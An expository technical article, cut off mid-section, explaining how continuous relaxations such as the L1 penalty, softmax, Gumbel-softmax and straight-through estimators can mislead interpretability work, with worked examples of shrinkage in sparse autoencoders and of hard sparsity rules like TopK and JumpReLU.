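# How continuous relaxations of discrete choices mislead interpretability and oversight

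## Discrete choices and their continuous approximations

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Many of its questions have discrete answers, such as whether a network represents some property of a text, whether a component belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour, or which input words belong in the explanation of a prediction. People who oversee AI systems ask questions of the same form when they watch a model's internals for warning signs.

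Discrete choices are hard to search because the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a researcher wants the 3 components, out of a network's 20, that best reproduce its behaviour on a task. A computer can try all $\binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140$ subsets. Choosing 30 components out of 200 gives about $4 \times 10^{35}$ subsets, which is too many for any computer to try. In linear regression, statisticians call this problem best subset selection. It is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every instance. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) reports that standard software stopped at about 30 variables, while a new method using modern integer-programming solvers found provably optimal subsets from hundreds of variables in minutes. Neural networks are far beyond that range. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) estimates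 that one image classifier built from logic gates has roughly $10^{3{,}699{,}056}$ possible gate assignments.

Gradient descent can handle very large numbers of variables, but it relies on calculating how the error changes when a variable changes slightly, which a yes-or-no variable can't do. So researchers give each component a weight between 0 and 1, use gradient descent to adjust the weights, and then count components with large weights as "in" and those with small weights as "out".

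A *relaxation* replaces a discrete choice with a continuous quantity. *Discretisation* turns the result back into a discrete answer by thresholding, rounding or taking the largest value. The *support* of a solution is the set of items with nonzero values, so asking which components a solution includes is asking about its support. The *discretisation gap* is the change in performance from discretising a trained relaxed solution.

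Rounding a continuous weight to a discrete choice can introduce a large error. If a component contributes 2 to an output whose target is 1, a weight of 0.5 hits the target exactly. Rounding the weight to 0 or 1 gives an output of 0 or 2, so the error is 1 either way. The effect is often milder in practice. In the logic-gate networks that Yousefi and colleagues studied, each unit uses a weighted mixture of 16 logic gates during training, and the finished network keeps only the gate with the largest weight. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, that last step could reduce accuracy by about 3%.

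### Four ways to soften a choice

**The L1 penalty.** Write $\|b\|_0$ for the number of non-zero entries of a vector $b$ (its L0) and $\|b\|_1 = \sum_i |b_i|$ for the sum of their absolute values (its L1). Best subset selection minimises the error $\|y - Xb\|^2$ subject to $\|b\|_0 \le k$. The count is flat wherever it doesn't jump, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The usual substitute, called the lasso in regression, minimises

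$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Xb\|^2 + \lambda \|b\|_1 .$$

The penalty pulls every entry towards zero with the same force $\lambda$, however small the entry already is, so it sets many entries to exactly zero. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) points out that, among penalties of the form $\sum_i |b_i|^p$, only $p = 1$ both produces exact zeros and keeps the problem convex, and therefore free of false local minima. The penalty also pulls the surviving entries towards zero, and the resulting systematic underestimate is called *shrinkage*, or feature suppression.

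To pick one of $n$ options, a program takes the one with the highest score $s_i$. Softmax instead gives each option the share $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by a *temperature* of 0.25 first changes the shares to about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003, but every share stays above zero at any positive temperature. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) shows that softmax gives the shares that maximise the average score plus an entropy term, which rewards spread. Without the entropy term, all the weight would go to the top option. Sparsemax uses a different reward for spread and can return exact zeros; for scores of 2, 1 and 0, it returns 1, 0 and 0.

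**Gumbel-softmax.** Sometimes a network should draw its choice at random, with learned probabilities $\pi_i$. Adding a particular kind of random noise $g_i$, called Gumbel noise, to each $\log \pi_i$ and taking the largest total does exactly that. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced "taking the largest" by a softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}} , \qquad \text{where } u_i = g_i + \log \pi_i \text{ is the noisy total of option } i.$$

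At a high temperature $\tau$ the samples are blends of the options, and lowering it makes them nearly discrete but the gradients noisier. Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, using soft samples to train and hard ones to evaluate. Gradient descent therefore improves the expected loss of the blends. Paulus, Choi and colleagues stress in *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* that this is a surrogate for the loss of the discrete choices, and they extend the method from picking one item to picking $k$ out of $n$. Hard-concrete masks, common in work on circuits, are a variant for yes-or-no choices that can reach exactly 0 and 1. Friede and Niepert (2023) proved in *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs* that the gradient reaching an option is at most proportional to that option's current weight, so an option that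 starts with a small weight may never be properly tested.

The **straight-through estimator** makes a hard choice when the network computes its output but uses a smooth gradient when the network learns. If a component has a soft weight $m = 0.7$ and the threshold is 0.5, the network runs with the value 1, but the update treats that 1 as though it were $m$. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and described it as a heuristic copying of the gradient. The name is used somewhat loosely, and *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude version, which sets the derivative to 1, from one derived from a probabilistic model of the unit. In both versions, the forward computation is discrete and the gradient is not the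 true gradient of anything the network computes. Yousefi and colleagues combined the estimator with Gumbel noise and cut the discretisation gap of their networks by 98%.

### Transformers, dictionaries and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, an *activation*, at each position. Each layer updates these activations using several *attention heads*, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. An attention head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, uses softmax to turn the scores into shares called *attention weights*, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Niculae and colleagues describe attention as a relaxed lookup, which fetches a blend of all entries instead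 of a single one. Some architectures also contain *gates* (unrelated to the logic gates above), which are learned factors that scale or mix the outputs of different parts.

Individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i ,$$

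where the $d_i$ are the directions and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any given input. Each unit $i$ is a *latent*. The property that a latent supposedly tracks, such as "this text is in French", is a *feature*, and whether the latent really tracks it is an empirical matter. An L1 penalty on the $f_i$ is one way to keep most of them at zero. Other SAEs select outright: TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU keeps every latent above a learned threshold.

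Researchers *ablate* a component by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, to see what depends on it. A *circuit* is a subset of the components, or of the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a task. Its *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. A *mask* assigns each component a number $m$, and the model runs with $m\,a + (1-m)\,\tilde a$ in place of the component's output $a$, where $\tilde a$ is the ablated value. The component is in the circuit if $m = 1$ and outside it if $m = 0$, but an intermediate value such as $m = 0.4$ corresponds to neither.

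*S^3martCirc* (2026) describes a line of work that finds circuits by optimising such soft masks under a sparsity penalty. *SafeSeek* (2026), which looks for the circuits behind safety behaviour, argues that a soft mask does not pick out a subgraph. The mask has to be made binary after training, so the circuit being tested is no longer the one that training optimised. *SafeSeek* uses a straight-through estimator for that reason. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), most circuit-discovery algorithms are heuristics or approximations, with no proof that the circuits they return are faithful.

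### Four kinds of error

A relaxed solution can be misleading about a network in four ways.

*Wrong size* means that the solution contains the right items with biased values. Shrinkage is the standard case. As Bertsimas and colleagues explain, the L1 penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, whereas best subset selection adds variables without shrinking their coefficients. Refitting the variables that L1 selected without the penalty removes this shrinkage. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, blend the refitted values with the original ones and call the result the relaxed lasso, although the ordinary lasso is already a relaxation in the sense used here. Refitting does not correct errors in which variables were selected.

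*Wrong selection* means that the best relaxed solution has a different support from the best discrete one. Take a target of $(4, 4)$ and three candidate vectors, $A = (1,1)$, $B = (4,0)$ and $C = (0,4)$. The best discrete solution is $A$ alone, with coefficient 4. But $B$ and $C$ with coefficient 1 each also sum to the target, and their coefficients have an L1 norm of 2, compared with 4 for $A$, so the L1 solution uses two vectors when one is enough. Rescaling the candidates to equal length fixes this example but not the general problem. *COMBSS* (2022), which proposes a different continuous method for subset selection, says that lasso solutions typically miss the best subset and in essence solve another problem.

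In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) tested the lasso under favorable conditions. They simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables, 200 of which had real effects, all equally large and far above the noise. Ranking the variables by ordinary least squares puts the 200 real ones on top almost every time. As they loosened the lasso's penalty, it selected its first false variable after about 32 real ones on average, and by the time it had found all 200, about 15% of its selections were false. Shrinkage is the main cause. A penalty strong enough to keep irrelevant variables out also shrinks the coefficients of the real ones. The unexplained remainder of the real effects then behaves like noise, and some irrelevant variables correlate with it by chance. Su and colleagues proved that this trade-off between finding real variables and excluding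 false ones persists even when the data contain no noise, and that an L0 penalty avoids it. Their theorem covers cases where the real variables are a fixed fraction of the total. When real variables are much rarer and their effects are strong enough, the lasso can select exactly the right ones.

Nearly discrete weights do not guarantee that a network will still work after rounding. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 100 units, each with a weight of 0.99 on "output 0" and 0.01 on "output 1". The soft total is 1. If the target is 1, this solution is perfect, but rounding the weights gives a total of 0. The best discrete network, with exactly one unit set to "output 1", would also have been perfect. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proved more generally that a relaxed logic-gate network can be globally optimal, with every unit arbitrarily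 close to certain, while the rounded network stays a fixed distance from the best discrete one. Gerlach also separates that distance from the discretisation gap and divides it further.

*Hidden information* arises because a fractional weight can carry more information than a yes or a no. A choice of one item out of 20 conveys at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. Twenty soft weights can convey far more, since a later part of the network can learn to treat 0.31 and 0.34 as different messages. An observer who reads both as "mostly off" then misses a difference that the network uses. The component with weight 0.5 in the earlier example is a mild instance, because the soft version computed the right output using a setting that matches no subset of components.

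The last error is a *wrong objective*, one whose exact solution would not identify the true structure. Suppose two attention heads do the same job and either suffices. The smallest faithful circuit contains only one, so an exhaustive search over subsets, which uses no relaxation, will leave out a head that is active whenever the intact model does the task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports a related problem, that the circuit a search returns can depend heavily on the performance metric and on how much deviation the researcher tolerates. Approximate search may cause some of that dependence, but a researcher using exact search would still have to choose the metric and the tolerance.

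Hard methods can remedy wrong size, wrong selection and hidden information, because all three come from the difference between the relaxed problem and the discrete one. Selecting items outright puts no pressure on their values, searching the discrete problem directly targets its own optimum, and passing on only zeros and ones leaves no fractions to carry information. Hard methods don't guarantee a good selection, however. A straight-through estimator follows a substitute gradient and may settle on a poor subset, and the exact solvers that would prevent this do not scale to language models. Hard methods also leave the objective unchanged, so, like soft methods, they do not correct a badly chosen one.

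### Performance and structure

Relaxation is still often the better choice when only performance matters. Hastie and colleagues found that best subset selection tends to predict better than the lasso when the signal is strong, but that the lasso tends to predict better when the data are noisy, because shrinkage then steadies the estimates. Jang and colleagues trained models to generate images of handwritten digits and evaluated them with hard choices. The models trained with soft samples did better than those trained straight-through (a test loss of 101.5 against 107.8 with ten-way choices). In neither case did it matter whether an individual weight was truly zero.

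The numbers can mislead when people read them as facts about the model. *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008), a review of the lasso and its relatives, notes that a few surplus variables with small coefficients are usually acceptable for prediction but are errors when the goal is to identify the true model. Niculae and colleagues cite a comparison on a task whose correct discrete structure was known. Relaxations and straight-through methods performed similarly, but the relaxations were worse at recovering the structure.

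Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that tuning the lasso for prediction can make it select the wrong variables. They wanted to find which variables in a large set depend directly on which others, and considered a case where all the variables are independent except for one correlated pair. With the L1 penalty that best predicts one variable of that pair, the probability that the lasso also selects irrelevant variables tends to 1 as the data and the number of candidate variables grow. A larger penalty can recover the right set, but it predicts less well.

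## Reading feature strengths from an L1-trained sparse autoencoder

Researchers often treat the strength $f_i$ of a latent as a measurement. They use it to list the features most active on a passage, to compare one feature across two inputs, and to decide whether a feature is present. If the SAE was trained with an L1 penalty, these strengths are systematically too low.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard L1 design. An encoder computes the strengths from the activation $x$ with one linear layer followed by a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then turns the strengths into a reconstruction $\hat x$, the weighted sum of directions $d_i$ described earlier. Training adjusts both to minimise, on average over many activations,

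$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + c \sum_i f_i .$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, and $c$ sets its weight.

### How the penalty shrinks a strength

Suppose that one feature is present with true strength $g$, and that the SAE has a latent pointing in exactly the right direction, with length 1. If the latent's strength is $f$, the loss is

$$(g - f)^2 + c f , \qquad f \ge 0 .$$

The derivative is $-2(g - f) + c$, which is zero at $f = g - c/2$. When $g$ is below $c/2$ the loss rises with every positive $f$, so the best choice is zero. Together,

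$$f = \max(0,\; g - c/2) .$$

Some shrinkage always pays. Lowering $f$ from $g$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds only $\varepsilon^2$ to the error but saves $c\,\varepsilon$ of penalty. With $c = 0.4$, every strength drops by 0.2:

| True strength | Strength in the SAE | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 100% |

The strongest feature was 2.5 times as strong as the second but now looks 4 times as strong. The weakest has disappeared, even though the SAE's direction for it is exactly right.

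Statisticians call this formula soft thresholding, and it is the exact lasso solution when the candidate variables are perpendicular. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an L1 SAE as an *amortised* lasso, meaning that the encoder learns to approximate the lasso solution in one pass instead of solving a new problem for each activation.

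In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the same effect with a slightly different loss. They averaged the squared error over the $d$ coordinates of the activation, which makes the error term $d$ times weaker relative to the penalty, so their latent has strength $g - cd/2$. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 coordinates per activation, using $c = 0.002$. Even with this small coefficient, the formula gives a shift of 0.51, so any feature weaker than that should disappear. Penalty coefficients from different papers are therefore comparable only if the error terms have the same scale.

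The derivation also assumed that $d_i$ has length 1, which training has to enforce. Dividing a strength by 100 and multiplying its direction by 100 leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged, but divides the penalty by 100. Without a constraint, gradient descent could keep lengthening the directions until the penalty was almost zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues hold every direction at length 1. Ge, Zhu and colleagues only cap the length at 1 in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They then discard latents whose directions are shorter than 0.99, reasoning that a useful latent would have grown to the cap. One can also penalise $f_i \|d_i\|$ instead of $f_i$, since rescaling doesn't change that product. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah,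 Danilov and colleagues ask researchers to record how they normalised the decoder, because the choice changes the scale of the strengths.

### Testing for shrinkage

Nobody knows the true feature strengths in a language model, so tests for shrinkage have to be indirect. Wright and Sharkey compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. In the first five layers of Pythia-70m, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the originals, and in the sixth they were almost the same length.

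That comparison overstates the problem somewhat. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than the original even when it has no bias, because the part that the SAE fails to explain is missing from it. An SAE that misses 20% of the squared length would have a ratio of about $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with no shrinkage at all. Their own measure asks whether rescaling all reconstructions by a common factor would reduce the error. The best factor is $1/\gamma$, where

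$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat x \cdot x]} .$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means no rescaling helps, and a value below 1 indicates shrinkage. For SAEs trained on the attention outputs of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, a Google language model, $\gamma$ was 0.72 with about 11 active latents per input, 0.84 with 50 and 0.90 with 330. A heavier penalty gives fewer active latents and more shrinkage, as the derivation predicts. Gated SAEs, the alternative design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed, had a $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 1.04 at the same site.

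The measure is an average, so it can hide errors in individual features. If the three features in the table lie along perpendicular directions, $\gamma = 0.68/0.88 \approx 0.77$. Dividing the SAE's strengths by 0.77 gives 1.04, 0.26 and 0. The strongest feature is now about right, but the second is still a third too low and the last is still missing. A missing feature adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so it does not affect $\gamma$. Other training faults can raise $\gamma$. One L1 SAE on Gemma-7B had a $\gamma$ of 2.18, and only 9% of its latents ever became active.

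Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a more direct test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They ran the encoder, froze the set of active latents and the decoder, and then re-optimised only the non-zero strengths to minimise reconstruction error, with no penalty. In the worked example this returns 1.0, 0.4 and 0. Statisticians use the same refitting step after the lasso. If the penalty has been holding strengths down, refitting should raise them on average, and it did in L1 SAEs trained on language models. In TopK SAEs, which need no penalty, refitting made smaller changes and did not systematically raise or lower strengths. Refitting improved the reconstructions of both kinds but closed only part of the gap between them, so the L1 SAEs must also have had worse decoder directions or worse selections of latents.

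In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a toy model with known features. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 of them well and dropping the other 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and refitted the strengths on 5,000 new activations. The comparison was between an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE, each with about 4 active latents. Refitting raised the L1 strengths by 22.5% on average and removed 91.2% of the squared error. It changed the TopK strengths by −0.05% on average, but still removed 64.8% of the error.

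The evidence for shrinkage is that refitting raised the average feature strength in the L1 SAE but not in the TopK SAE. A large improvement from refitting is not enough to show shrinkage, because the TopK SAE also improved greatly and had no penalty to shrink its strengths. Its encoder had set some strengths too high and others too low. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that some encoder error is unavoidable in general, since an encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse combination of features, even when a slower method could recover them all.

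Feature strengths can still be biased in an SAE trained without the L1 penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a form of shrinkage caused by superposition, the packing of more features into an activation than it has dimensions. A feature's recovered strength falls as its direction overlaps more with others, and in severe cases it vanishes. Wright and Sharkey discuss another possible cause, regression dilution, in which noise in the encoder's input lowers the coefficients the encoder learns. They expected this to affect rare features most, because more of the activity in a rare feature's latent would come from interference.

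Bal also compared how well the two methods found the right directions. A feature counts as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The last column gives the share of the 22 well-represented features that were recovered, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1, $c = 0.1$ | 4.42 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
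| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.00 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| L1, $c = 0.03$ | 7.90 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK, $k = 9$ | 8.99 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| L1, $c = 0.01$ | 10.69 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| TopK, $k = 13$ | 12.92 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

With about 4 active latents, TopK recovered every feature in every run, and L1 recovered about 17 of the 22. With more active latents, TopK no longer recovers more features than L1, although its reconstruction error is roughly a tenth as large. Each feature in the toy model is non-zero on 5% of inputs, so only about 1.1 of the 22 are present at a time, and even 4 latents are more than the task needs. The data are stronger evidence that L1 distorts feature strengths than that TopK generally finds better directions. They also come from a single small synthetic model, and Bal treats the absolute numbers as a calibration for an easy case. A matching direction also doesn't guarantee that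 a latent detects the feature. Bal found latents that matched a feature almost perfectly but never became active when it was present.

### Repairs that keep the L1 penalty

A hard selection rule can replace the L1 penalty, but the penalty is sometimes useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model, and focuses on the direction along which its activations vary most. One latent aligned with that direction can reconstruct the activations' component along it exactly, and so can several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution, but L1 favors the single latent. Two latents at 60 degrees on either side of the direction each need a strength of 1 to match one aligned latent with a strength of 1, so their penalty is twice as large. Adding an L1 term to the TopK loss made the important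 features more similar between training runs with different random seeds.

Refitting is the simplest repair for the shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent of a trained SAE an extra scaling factor and continued training without the penalty. They kept the encoder frozen because training parts of it as well made far more latents active. Training only the scaling factors and a bias term reduced the squared error by 6%. It also removed 16% of the increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly the language model predicts text) caused by running the model on reconstructed activations. Training the decoder directions as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%, which still left about three quarters of the perplexity increase. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs for GPT-2 in the same way before using them to trace circuits.

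A scaling factor can't properly correct for the L1 penalty, because the penalty subtracts from feature strengths while the factor multiplies them. Suppose a feature has strength 1.0 on one input and 0.4 on another, and the SAE gives 0.8 and 0.2. The best single factor, 1.29, produces 1.04 and 0.26, so the ratio between the two inputs stays at 4 when it should be 2.5. Adding an offset of 0.2 would fix this case. Gao and colleagues' refitting would also fix it, but it has to optimise the strengths separately for every input.

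Wright and Sharkey's measurements also suggest that the one-latent formula is incomplete. The formula correctly predicts that weaker latents need larger factors (the correlation between a latent's log strength and its factor was −0.71). But it also predicts that a feature's frequency makes no difference, because a latent incurs error and penalty only when its feature is present. More frequent latents actually needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79.

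As with the lasso, refitting cannot bring back a feature that the penalty has removed, and the remaining strengths can change to account for part of the missing feature. For example, an activation might have one feature at strength 1.0 and another at 0.1, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between their directions. With $c = 0.4$, the L1 solution drops the weaker feature, and refitting then gives the stronger one a strength of 1.05 instead of 1.0.

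The encoder of a gated SAE has two paths. One, the gate, determines which latents are active, and the other determines how strong they are. Only the gate's scores enter the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain the benefit with a noisy latent. When its feature is absent, interference from other features makes the latent's input vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When the feature is present, the input varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary ReLU latent with its threshold at 0 gives the right strength, but is active half the time when the feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces this to about 16% of the time. However, the ReLU's output is the distance above the threshold, so an input of 2 now gives 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but exaggerates the variation, since an input of 2.5 gives 3 and one of 1.5 gives 1. With separate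 paths, the gate can open at 1 while an input of 2 still gives a strength of 2.

At many sites, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for comparable reconstructions. To test how much of this improvement came from removing shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the performance gap remained. The L1 penalty had also led training to worse directions, which correcting the strengths can't fix.

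Gated SAEs also drop weak features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the gate by using its scores alone to reconstruct the activation, under the L1 penalty. For a single latent this is the same problem as before, with the solution $\max(0, g - c/2)$, so the gate opens only if $g$ exceeds $c/2$. In the worked example, a gated SAE would give 1.0, 0.4 and 0.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) changed the penalty itself. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, they replace $\sum f_i$ with $\sum f_i^p$ and lower $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, which they call p-annealing. L1 pushes all strengths toward zero equally hard, but at $p = 0.2$ the push on a strength of 0.1 is about six times the push on a strength of 1, so strong latents shrink less and weak ones are more likely to be removed. They lower $p$ gradually because starting low makes training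 more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. On models trained on chess and Othello games, where the true board position is known, the method matched gated SAEs with less computation. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a separate problem, that SAEs trained with p-annealing alone on Pythia-160M ended up using only about 73% of their latents.

Chaudhry and colleagues give each latent its own penalty weight, which falls as the latent's average activity rises. This spares consistently active latents most of the penalty, and hence most of the shrinkage, but penalises inactive ones heavily. They also add a small penalty on squared strengths, which stabilises the solution but slightly reduces reconstruction accuracy. Because the weighting depends on activity averaged over all inputs, it can penalise rare features heavily even when they are strong. A feature with strength 5 on one input in a thousand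 has the same average, and so the same heavy penalty, as a feature with strength 0.05 on one input in ten. They acknowledge that the weighting could eliminate a latent that stays inactive early in training, and they delay it to give latents time to develop.

### When the shift changes a conclusion

If every strength falls by the same amount and stays above zero, the order of the features doesn't change, and neither does the difference in a feature's strength between two inputs. For example, if strengths of 1.0 and 0.4 fall to 0.8 and 0.2, they still differ by 0.6. A researcher who chooses a cut-off from one SAE's strengths and applies it only to that SAE doesn't need to correct for the shift.

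The SAE doesn't preserve the ratios between feature strengths or their totals. Suppose one feature has strength 0.15 on each of 100 tokens and another has strength 1.0 on each of 10. Their true totals are 15 and 10. With $c = 0.4$, the SAE gives totals of 0 and 8, so a summary of the whole text would rank the features in the wrong order and omit the one that contributed more.

Fixed cut-offs and comparisons between SAEs are also unreliable. Ge and colleagues discarded every latent whose strength never reached 1 and corrected the suppression only afterwards, so they may have lost latents whose true maximum was slightly above 1. They also used a 50% larger L1 coefficient for attention outputs than for their other SAEs. Other things being equal, this makes the suppression 50% larger too, so a feature could look weaker in an attention output only because of the coefficient.

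Shrinkage also affects experiments that remove a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the chosen latent and leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so that the error doesn't distort the result. But that error contains the missing part of a shrunken feature. In the example, setting the latent from 0.2 to 0 removes only half of a feature whose true strength is 0.4. If the model's behaviour barely changes, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't depend on the feature.

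The shift also varies between latents when active latents overlap. Consider three features, each with a true strength of 1. The first two have perpendicular directions, and the third has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of them. With $c = 0.4$, the lasso solution gives the first two a strength of 0.71 and the third a strength of 1.14. Raising the third latent lets the other two fall by more, which lowers the total penalty. Ranking the features by these values would put the third well ahead of the other two, even though all three are equally strong. Refitting would restore all three to 1, since none was set to zero.

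## Choosing a hard sparsity rule and the number of active latents

The hard sparsity rules TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU select latents outright, which avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Each rule still requires someone to choose the SAE's L0, the average number of active latents per input, and a bad choice can distort nearly every direction in the dictionary.

### How the rules select latents

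The encoder gives each latent a score, and the rule determines which scores are kept as strengths. The table shows the scores of the same five latents on two inputs. TopK and BatchTopK use $k = 2$, and the JumpReLU thresholds are 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0.

| Input | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps | JumpReLU keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.0, 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0, 0.9 |
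| B | 2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4, 0.3 | 2.5, 2.2 | 2.5, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.5, 2.2, 1.8 |

With TopK, the researcher sets L0, the number of active latents, directly, but that number is the same for every input. Input A seems to contain one strong feature and input B seems to contain four, but TopK gives each input two active latents.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed ranking all the scores in a batch of $n$ inputs together and keeping the highest $n \times k$, so that some inputs can get more latents than others. An SAE they trained this way on GPT-2 used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. The inputs with very few latents came from the marker that opens each text, where the activation carries little information.

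BatchTopK ranks scores across a batch, so whether a latent is active on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They average the lowest surviving score from each of many batches and treat every latent that scores above that average as active. So a BatchTopK SAE follows a slightly different rule in use than in training.

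JumpReLU's learned thresholds differ from latent to latent. It keeps input A's score of 0.9 because the second latent has a low threshold, and sets input B's score of 1.4 to zero because the fourth latent has a high one.

### Training through a hard choice

In TopK and BatchTopK, the gradient passes only through the latents that the rule kept. For almost every input this is the exact gradient of the loss, since a tiny change in the weights doesn't change which latents the rule keeps. But it contains no information about how the loss would change if the rule kept a different latent. A latent that is never kept gets no gradient and stays unused, and is called dead. The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss. It takes the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, uses the highest-scoring dead latents (usually 512 of them) to reconstruct that part, and adds their error to the training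 loss with a small coefficient, usually 1/32.

JumpReLU has a different difficulty. A latent with score $z$ and threshold $\theta$ outputs $z$ above the threshold and 0 below it. Moving $\theta$ slightly changes nothing unless it crosses $z$, so the true derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero on practically every input, and gradient descent could never learn the thresholds. Training relies on a straight-through estimator instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the version they use:

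$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} := \begin{cases} -\theta/\varepsilon & \text{if } |z - \theta| < \varepsilon/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\theta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a score of 1.05 gives $-5$ and a score of 1.2 gives 0, although the true derivative is zero for both. The made-up value accounts for the drop of size $\theta$ in the output when $\theta$ rises past a score, which the formula spreads evenly over a window of width $\varepsilon$. Averaged over many inputs, this value approximates the derivative of the latent's average output. A narrow window makes the approximation closer but includes few inputs, while a wide one includes scores far from the threshold.

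JumpReLU also needs a penalty, because without one the thresholds could fall until every latent was active. The natural penalty is the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso follow a recipe from Anthropic that replaces the count with $\sum_i \tanh(4 f_i \|d_i\|)$. If the directions $d_i$ have length 1, a latent with strength $f_i = 1$ counts as 0.999 and one with strength 0.1 counts as 0.38. The penalty's slope is only 0.005 for the strong latent, against 3.4 for the weak one, so it causes almost none of the shrinkage that L1 does. A JumpReLU SAE of this kind is still hard only when it runs, because gradient descent trains it with a soft count and a surrogate slope at each threshold.

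The penalty coefficient determines L0 only indirectly, so a researcher who wants a particular L0 has to search for the right coefficient. To get roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B.

At the same L0, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both language models tested. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU did less damage to Gemma's predictions at 32 and 64 active latents.

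### The penalty that each rule solves

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, connected these rules to explicit penalties. Given scores $u_i$, the *proximal operator* of a penalty $R$ returns the vector $v$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (v_i - u_i)^2 + \lambda R(v), \qquad v_i \ge 0 .$$

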